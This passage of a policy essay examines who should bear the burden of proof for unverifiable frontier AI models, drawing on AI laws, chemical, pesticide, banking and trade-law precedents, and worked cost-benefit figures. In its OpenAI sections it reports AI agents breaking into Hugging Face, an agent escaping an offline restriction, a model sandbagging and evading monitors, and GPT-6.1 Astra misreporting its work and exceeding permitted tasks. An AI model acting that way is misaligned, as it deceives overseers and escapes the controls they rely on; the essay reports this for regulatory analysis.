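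The graduated method is easier to transfer to AI regulation than the charge. Banks with 150, 15 and 5 observations all fall short of 200, but the rule treats them differently. An AI regulator could likewise make a less pessimistic assumption about a model that has passed a moderately good test than about one that nobody has tested.

### Placing the model in a stricter category

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Showing this directly would take tests and argument, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps)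 to train it.

Developers can estimate this number before training begins. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. With half as much text the figure is 0.9 × 10^25 and the presumption does not apply, although the two models might be about equally dangerous.

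Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

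The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It has to explain why the model's capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models already in the category. The developer therefore has to make the case for excluding a model above 10^25 operations, and the Commission has to make the case for including one below it.

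This presumption differs from a precautionary default for unverifiable systems in two ways. It applies to large models whether or not the tests work, so even a developer with excellent evidence of safety has to ask for an exemption. It also stops well short of presuming the worst, because a developer that carries out the extra duties may release its model without approval.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, comes closer to dealing with missing evidence. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept, including a safety margin that has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that users might get around. They agree to go ahead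 with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable with the margin included.

Unlike the tenfold factor for children, this margin has no set value. Each developer chooses its own, so two developers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions and both comply. A single number would have been hard to justify because the Code covers risks as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the drafters could have set a provisional margin for each risk and let developers argue for a smaller one, as Congress did for pesticides.

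### Easy triggers and disputed rebuttals

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence while evidence is missing | Evidence that lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | 1 tonne or more a year | No manufacture or sale | A complete registration file |
| US pesticide law | Setting a limit for a residue in food | Limit ten times stricter | Reliable data that another margin is safe for children |
| Basel | Too few real prices | Capital for a stress scenario or for the maximum loss | Enough real prices, or for the maximum loss an accepted scenario |
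| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Extra duties for systemic risk | Substantiated arguments that the model is an exception |

Under all these rules, the company pays for the tests, which is hardest on small companies. REACH reduces the burden by requiring companies that register the same chemical to share animal-study data and split the cost. AI developers rarely sell the same model, so they cannot share results this way. But they could share the cost of building a test and measuring how many dangerous models it catches, which is probably the larger expense.

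Other people also lose out when the evidence isn't provided. Factories lose a chemical, apple growers lose a pesticide, and small companies may find it harder to sell their shares to banks. A regulator that counts only the developer's losses will underestimate the total losses from its rule.

The triggers require little judgement. An inspector can check a tonnage, a count of prices or an estimate of training operations against company records, and the pesticide margin applies automatically. Judgement comes later, when someone has to decide whether data are reliable or arguments substantiated. This order favours caution, because the company remains bound by the rule while the two sides argue. If the regulator first had to win a dispute about the trigger, the product would usually stay on sale in the meantime. Basel's rule is unusual because a bank can also rebut the presumption by counting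 prices.

A rule that begins to apply when "the tests can no longer settle the question" has a disputed trigger. A developer could contest each of the four points on the checklist for failed tests, and might sell the model for a year while it did so. The regulator could avoid this by using a trigger that anyone can read and leaving the quality of the tests to the rebuttal. For models like Heron, the rule might read:

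*A model that its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as able to carry out a 40-hour network intrusion, until the certifier accepts evidence that it cannot.*

A developer with a sound test would quickly overcome the presumption, but would have no valid evidence to submit if the test were broken. The rule would also cover some large models that are obviously harmless, such as one that only forecasts the weather, so the certifier would need a fast procedure for them. It would miss small models that are unusually good at hacking. The regulator would need a power like the Commission's to add these to the list, and would have to provide the evidence itself.

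### What AI laws make companies prove

No major AI law in force in late 2026 makes developers prove that a frontier model is safe before they release it. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since a large model carries extra duties until its developer shows that it is an exception. But if the Commission wants to force a developer to reduce a risk, the burden is on the Commission. It first has to evaluate the model, and the evaluation has to raise a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model where necessary and appropriate. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how much evidence it will require.

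California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. The law does not set a maximum level of risk for the model. A developer complies if it honestly reports that its tests were inconclusive and that its framework allows release anyway.

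The state has to prove any violation, and the maximum fine is $1 million. Even if the state caught every offender, a fine of that size would be far too small to deter the developer in the earlier example, who stood to gain $50 million from a worthless safety case. The published framework may be a stronger deterrent, because customers, journalists and courts can compare it with what the developer did.

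New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state would still have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. The governor and the legislature then agreed on amendments that dropped the prohibition and followed California's approach. Under the final law, developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

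California may soon go further. After AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies in 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four experts for recommendations, which he published on 18 November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), state officials would be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

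These recommendations divide the burden of proof. Before an emergency shutdown, officials would have to conclude that the system is dangerous, while developers of large systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. This duty is sensible for unverifiable systems because a developer can switch a model off in front of an inspector without knowing how dangerous the model is. The independent tests could shift more of the burden to developers, but only if the standards count an inconclusive result as a failure. The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not propose bills based on them until December.

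The choice of who judges the developer's evidence also matters. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Newsom's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would stop developers from choosing the auditor most likely to accept their rebuttal. The state has already passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations (SB 813) and a public register of AI auditors (AB 1405).

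Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would instead put the burden on the government. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on reporting by Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing at least $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only a federal court in Washington, D.C., could order the halt.

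Under such a law, an inconclusive test would favour the developer. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would not show an imminent risk. Requiring a court order would protect companies from officials who act on a rumour or a political grudge, and a judge from outside the industry would review the evidence. But the requirement suits dangers that the government can demonstrate, and a model that nobody can evaluate would stay on sale.

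In an outline for legislation on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and that the government be able to block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies would also have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further. A bill would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If a company had to show that it was on the right side of a threshold, the default would be precautionary. If it were presumed to meet the threshold unless someone showed that it had crossed it, the default would remain permissive.

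He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A waiting period is easy to enforce because it requires no evidence about the model. For the same reason, it ends on schedule even if the company has learned nothing by then.

### Waiting for an agency to bring the evidence

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, so its default depends on what companies choose to do. On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports how they said they would respond to a warning from the intelligence services or the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate at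 once and could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

Both men were describing a permissive default in which the company decides whether the evidence is convincing. A promise to act on convincing evidence is still worth having, since a company that ignored a warning from the intelligence services would be far worse. But the promise does not help with an unverifiable system, because the agency would have no convincing evidence to present.

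The agency may not even be able to look for evidence that a model is dangerous. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that AISI can test a model only if the company volunteers it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the committee that the institute does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one the institute considers dangerous. In an ordinary lawsuit, a party that has to prove something can usually demand documents from the other side. AISI would have to prove the danger without that right.

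On the same day, Ken McCallum, the head of the intelligence service MI5, said the misuse of AI he took most seriously was its potential to transform biological weapons, although this had not yet happened. His warning shows how little the companies' promises would cover. He had a mechanism and a reason for concern, which might be enough to make a worst case plausible, but he did not claim evidence against a particular model.

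OpenAI could answer that it does not wait for agencies. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon pointed out that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed far enough. This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons. But its tests had found a fault, which counts against release under either default. The harder case for the company would be a model that passed its tests when those tests could not have detected much.

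Both companies also told the committee they favoured some mandatory rules. Duff Gordon would start with incident reporting, while Booth-Smith said voluntary commitments were not enough. A duty to report incidents gives a regulator evidence only after something has gone wrong, so by itself it would not change who bears the burden of proof before release. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's welcomed Britain's existing regulators for individual industries.

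The companies added that they do not always control a model when another firm runs it for customers. This weakens any rule that relies on withdrawing a model after the evidence is available, and is a reason to settle the burden of proof before the developer hands the model over.

In September the British government rejected an emergency shutdown power that members of the House of Lords had proposed. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. A British rule on evidence would not stop foreign misuse either, but it could make companies produce their evidence before they sell to British customers, and other governments could then use that evidence.

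The committee has since asked for a law in its report *Guardrails for Growth*, which the Society for Computers & Law summarises in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable and a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification and delay or prohibit deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, and a material change to a system would lead to a new assessment.

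A duty to substantiate claims applies only to claims a developer chooses to make, so a company could avoid it by releasing a model without any statement about biological weapons. The committee also lists the lack of mandatory safety assessments before deployment as a gap to close. Such assessments could prevent companies from avoiding scrutiny this way if the law specified which dangers the assessments had to cover. The law would also have to specify what the regulator should do when an assessment covers the right danger but cannot settle whether the model poses it.

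## Choosing what the presumption triggers

Suppose a law counts an inconclusive assessment against the developer. A regulator that presumes Heron can break into a hospital network still has to decide whether to ban Heron, let only security firms use it, or ask for better filters.

Even if a model is presumed dangerous, harm isn't certain, because most of the available responses can limit people's exposure to it. A regulator that treated every presumed danger as a certain disaster would withhold every unverifiable model and never use the milder responses.

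### From better filters to no release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve AI companies. Besides capability thresholds, the policies share measures against theft of the weights, measures against misuse by customers, and conditions for halting deployment. A model can also cause harm by doing something nobody authorised, even if no one steals or misuses it. A response that addresses one of these dangers may not reduce the others.

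The mildest response is to prepare. In March 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks (Newman, Raman and colleagues, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025). Google thought a version in the next few months might reach the full threshold, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Preparing early can shorten a later delay, but it doesn't protect anyone from the model already on sale.

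A developer can also release the model with stronger *safeguards*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers (programs that scan for signs of abuse). It also looks for misuse afterwards in order to disrupt it. When tested on attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

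That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each new trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The other layers are meant to catch such attackers, but none of them helps once a thief has copied the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

*Limited access* reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This keeps out most criminals, though a tester could be dishonest or lose control of an account. It also does little to protect against a model that exceeds its instructions, because that can happen to an honest user.

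Under *internal use only*, no customer can misuse the model, but staff still run it, often with fewer filters and more powerful tools than customers get. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes another incident, on 20 September, in which an agent in training was supposed to work offline but got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A regulator that accepts internal use as the safe option should therefore ask how well the developer isolates the model.

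A *training pause* keeps developers from producing a more capable successor before the safeguards are ready, and prevents accidents in the paused runs. It does not change existing models.

*No release* protects the public from misuse of the model more than any other option, but it gives up all the model's benefits. The weights also remain on the developer's servers, where staff can use them and others can try to steal them. To rule out theft, the developer would have to delete them.

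Most of these choices are reversible, but a developer cannot recall published weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual abuse images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely. Transformer adds that users can easily remove a language model's safeguards once they have its weights. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has few options between keeping control of the model and giving it up permanently.

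### Comparing the options in numbers

Suppose a model would bring benefits of 50 a year, in arbitrary units, but has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 1,000 if released. The break-even formula favors release because the chance of that loss is below the threshold of 5 percent. But the formula compares release only with no release, and the developer could also wait for a test or release the model with restrictions.

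The test takes three months, so a model that passes has nine months left in the year and brings benefits of 37.5. It wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, 980 are harmless and 931 of them pass. If the test catches 90 percent of the 20 dangerous ones, 2 of those pass as well. The average value of waiting is therefore

(933 × 37.5 − 2 × 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 33.

A weaker test that catches only half the dangerous models lets 10 through, and the value drops to about 25. A restricted release, with filters and limits on access, keeps 80 percent of the benefit and removes 75 percent of the harm.

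| Option | Average value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 | −950 |
| Wait for a test that catches 90 percent | 33 | −962.5 |
| Wait for a test that catches 50 percent | 25 | −962.5 |
| Restricted release | 35 | −210 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

On average, restricted release is best and waiting for the strong test comes second. Waiting for the weak test is worse than releasing the model immediately, because the developer gives up a quarter of the year's benefit for a pass that proves little.

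Under maximin, the developer does not release the model, since every other option could end in a loss. Maximin also ranks waiting for the strong test below immediate release. The worst outcome in both cases is a dangerous model on sale, but the developer that waited has also lost three months of benefits. Under this rule, a developer has no reason to improve a test unless the improved test would never miss a dangerous model.

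The strong test flags 49 harmless models and 18 dangerous ones, so a flagged model has about a 27 percent chance of being dangerous. Withholding it is right even though it is probably harmless, because that chance of losing 1,000 far outweighs nine months of benefits.

The figures cover one year and rest on several assumptions. Benefits arrive evenly over the year. A dangerous model does its full damage however late in the year it goes on sale, and a flagged model stays off the market for the rest of the year. Restrictions reduce the size of the loss. If they reduced its probability instead, the average value of a restricted release would be the same, but its worst outcome would be −960. The last assumption is that nothing goes wrong during the three months the developer waits, although a thief could steal the model in that time.

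### What changes the order

The chance that the model is dangerous matters a great deal. Call it *p*. Then the values are

- 50 − 1,000*p* for immediate release,
- 40 − 250*p* for restricted release,
- about 35.6 − 132*p* for waiting for the strong test.

Immediate release is the best option when *p* is below about 1.3 percent. Restricted release is best from there to about 3.7 percent, and waiting is best from 3.7 to about 27 percent. Above that, all three options produce a net loss on average, so the developer should not release the model.

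For an unverifiable system, nobody knows *p* well enough to pick a range with confidence. Suppose informed estimates run from 0.5 to 10 percent. Each of the three options is then best for some values of *p*, but they differ in how far they can fall short of the best option. Waiting can fall short by up to 10, immediate release by up to 72, and restricted release by up to about 7. A regulator that used minimax regret would therefore choose restricted release, without having to settle on a value of *p*.

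The case for restricted release depends on the restrictions working. If they removed less than half the harm, immediate release would be better, because the developer would be giving up a fifth of the benefit for too little protection. If they removed none of it, restricted release would be worth only 20. A developer that publishes weights with filters anyone can remove is in roughly this position.

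The strong test's value also depends on how long it takes. With *p* back at 2 percent, it would beat restricted release if it took less than about two and a half months, and would be worse than immediate release if it took nearly four. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would be worth 34.9, just short of restricted release, if it took three months and raised the same false alarms. A three-month test has to catch about 75 percent of dangerous models to be better than immediate release.

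The ranking of the options depends on the one-year limit. Over two years, with twice the benefit but the same possible loss, immediate release is worth 80, waiting for the strong test slightly less than 80, and restricted release 75. If a model left on sale twice as long also did twice the damage, waiting for the strong test would be best, at about 78, followed by restricted release at 70 and immediate release at 60. A regulator therefore needs to ask whether it fears a single disaster or harm that builds up for as long as the model is available.

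The developer can combine restricting and testing by releasing the model with restrictions, running the strong test in the meantime, and then either lifting the restrictions or withdrawing the model. This brings in 10 during the first three months and 35 afterwards. The expected loss is 6.5 if a dangerous model does its damage as soon as it reaches users, and less than 3 if the damage is spread over the year. The combination is therefore worth between about 38 and 42, which is more than any option in the table. The developer must be able to withdraw the model, so this works for access over the internet, but it works for weights only if the developer keeps them private until the test is over.

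### When OpenAI could not rule out danger

OpenAI has faced this choice several times since 2025. Its Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Could not rule out the danger |
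| February 2026 | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Could not rule out the danger |
| 7 August 2026 | Stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Could not rule out the Critical level |
| Until 28 August 2026 | Paused some training for two weeks and a large training run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 1 September 2026 | Designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity | Test findings |
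| 3 September 2026 | Began releasing Astra with limited hacking functions | Considered its safeguards sufficient |
| By 25 September 2026 | Stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models | The agent that reached a public chatbot |
| 28 September 2026 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Test findings |

The first two decisions were clear precautionary defaults. They concerned ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either had reached the High level, but it applied the safeguards for that level and released both. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it had already set out how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing.

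The August decision went further because the presumed level was higher. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

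OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every application in which Astra acted on its own, using monitors that read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a review. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about a model that nobody outside the company could use yet. A ban on release would not have reduced the danger during development, and a complete halt would have stopped the tests that could resolve the uncertainty.

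The results came 25 days later. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

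The presumption therefore turned out to be right about Astra. But Astra was a single, easy case, because the early results already pointed towards the Critical level. It does not show how often OpenAI would be right about a model whose tests were merely uninformative.

It is harder to tell how much the presumption delayed Astra. OpenAI says it held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. During the same period, it paused training because of the Hugging Face break-in, even though Astra had no part in the break-in. Attributing the whole delay to uncertainty about the Critical level would therefore overstate the presumption's effect.

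OpenAI began to release Astra two days after the Critical designation, even though the danger was confirmed, because it had decided that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Customers got most of the model, but OpenAI withheld the advanced hacking functions. It also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

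This was close to the restricted release in the example, and it also depends on how much harm the restrictions remove. The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results can be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. They suggest that a regulator should not assume a model that behaves well in one simulation will behave well in general.

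OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra violates restrictions less often overall. Still, monitoring was less reliable on the more capable model, so a regulator that has accepted a safeguard for one model needs to test it again on the next.

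OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

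Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the new model's persistence and the risk that it would carry on without permission. According to Mint, the model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Filters against criminals would not have solved this problem, because customers with ordinary tasks could run into it, and that is a good reason to change or withhold the model.

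Customers probably also lost less when GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld than the model's size would suggest, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. The benefit of a release is the improvement over what people already have. In the example, suppose customers can already use a safe older model and the new one would add benefits of only 10 a year. Immediate release would then lose 10 on average, restricted release would be worth 3, and waiting three months for the strong test would be worth 5. Customers therefore lose less from a delay when the developer releases new models every few months.

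In these decisions, uncertainty about capabilities led OpenAI to add safeguards and stop some internal work, which shows that a company can act on a danger it has not proved. But the broad training pauses followed incidents, and the cancelled release followed bad test results. OpenAI's record contains no example of the company giving up a release solely because its tests were inconclusive.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

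The Chinese developer DeepSeek, well known for models whose weights anyone can download, released the weights of its v3.2 model about a year before it published its safety policy. The publication Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation, but thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy on systemic risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company assesses a model separately for publication of its weights and for use through its website or its programming interface. Approval for one does not carry over to the other. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers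 by comparing it with models that already exist. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* set out the conditions:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model with public weights | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model but below the global frontier | Analyse the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce it, test the model without guardrails, get approval from an ethics committee, and consider releasing in stages |
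| L3 | At or above the global frontier | As a rule, no publication unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin |

The L3 condition is a precautionary default for a single kind of release. Before it releases the weights, DeepSeek has to show that the remaining risk is far enough below a red line and record the evidence. It does not need to find the model dangerous to withhold them. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

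Separating the two channels gives a middle option to a company that used to publish its weights routinely. DeepSeek could run an L3 model on its own servers, with filters and monitoring, and keep the weights private until it had better evidence. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the question is seldom whether to release a model, but usually through which channel and under what conditions. Exame also notes that DeepSeek has not announced plans to withhold any particular model.

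DeepSeek tests models without its online service's filters before publishing their weights, because a downloaded copy does not include those filters. This is the right way to estimate how much harm the restrictions remove. Testing the company's own chatbot would count protection that a downloaded copy lacks.

The tiers are relative, which helps when tests run out of hard tasks. If DeepSeek's model and the best foreign model both score close to 100 percent, the test cannot show which is more capable. A model that equals the frontier belongs in L3, so on a straightforward reading a tie puts DeepSeek's model under the stricter treatment. An absolute threshold beyond the test's range would leave the company arguing about whether the model had crossed it.

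The drawback is that a model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model that could help with cyberattacks. If another company publishes the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This is partly reasonable, since publishing a weaker model adds little harm when a stronger one is free to download. But the weaker model may be cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and it gives attackers another tool if defenders learn to block the stronger one. A careless competitor could also lower the requirements for every company that uses such a rule by publishing a strong model.

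The red lines do not change with the competition, so they matter more than the tiers for a truly dangerous model. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says it bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. That is understandable in a field with few agreed measurements, but it means two competent committees could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a margin exists.

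DeepSeek's committee will have at least seven members, from departments including management, security, law and product development, and may invite outside experts when necessary. Newman and colleagues also recommend safety margins, but they want governments, researchers and civil society to help set the thresholds, because a company has an interest in releasing its own model. DeepSeek keeps the record of its safety margin internally, so if it publishes the weights of an L3 model, outsiders will know that the committee found the margin sufficient but may be unable to check how large it was.

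## Setting the terms on which the presumption ends

If nobody says what evidence would end a presumption, a temporary delay can turn into a permanent ban that nobody decided on or had to defend. The regulator should therefore decide at the start what evidence would end the presumption, who will judge it, and when.

### Provisional measures in trade law

International trade law has a rule for temporary precautions. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), in force since 1995, covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Governments may choose how much protection they want but generally may not keep a measure in place without sufficient scientific evidence. The agreement is meant to stop governments from misusing health rules to protect their own producers (Jean Monnet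 Program, 2025).

Article 5.7 contains what Lang (2008) calls an exemption, which allows a government that lacks sufficient evidence to adopt a measure provisionally, based on the pertinent information it has. In return, the government must seek the information needed for a more objective risk assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time."

In a 1999 case against Japan, the WTO's Appellate Body held that what counts as a reasonable time depends on the type of measure and on how difficult the missing information is to obtain. Japan had required exporters to show separately for each variety of certain fruits that their treatment killed the codling moth, a pest of apples. The missing information was relatively easy to collect and Japan had not collected it, so Article 5.7 did not protect the requirement. By the same reasoning, six months might be more than enough for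 a written test of an AI model but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

Article 5.7 requires the government to look for the evidence, while a precautionary default for AI leaves most of that work to the developer. But only the regulator can say how much evidence would be enough, and a developer cannot arrange a classified test of nuclear knowledge by itself.

### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

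In June 1999, five European Union governments declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing them. The EU never passed a law suspending approvals and later denied that a moratorium existed, but applications stayed in the approval process. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the WTO in 2003.

The WTO panel's ruling, *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. The moratorium broke a procedural rule in the SPS Agreement that requires governments to complete their approval procedures without undue delay. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

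The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that caution took time. The panel accepted that governments may be cautious, but it did not accept limited evidence as a reason to put off a decision indefinitely. Governments could instead refuse an application and reconsider it later, or approve a product for a limited time or with conditions. An AI regulator has the same choices, so it has little excuse for leaving a developer without an answer.

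Six EU countries had also banned particular crops that the EU had approved, and the EU defended the bans under Article 5.7. The panel rejected this defence because the EU's scientific committees had already assessed the crops. The evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, even though some governments still doubted the result.

The panel did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe, or whether the EU may require approval before sale. It also declined to say whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. The ruling therefore does not prove that the EU was wrong to worry. It came more than seven years after the moratorium began, long enough for an AI developer to replace its models many times. Litigation is too slow to end a presumption about an AI model, so the rule itself has to set the deadlines.

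### Better tests and limited release

Suppose a regulator presumes that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, can carry out a 40-hour attack on a hospital network. The most direct way to rebut this is with a sound test that places Heron clearly below that level. The test must also resemble the real danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings used.

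A better test can also end the presumption by confirming the danger, as happened with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called its August assessment preliminary. Once the company designated the model as Critical, the safeguards were based on a finding rather than a presumption.

Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks used by a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

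A clean record in limited use is weaker evidence. If 2,000 vetted testers use Heron for three months and none of them misuses it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 percent on the share of such people who would misuse it. Among 10 million customers, that could be 15,000 people. Vetting also keeps out the criminals the regulator is worried about. Limited release gives better evidence about whether a model exceeds its instructions, because honest users can encounter that problem too.

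### Proving that the safeguards would hold

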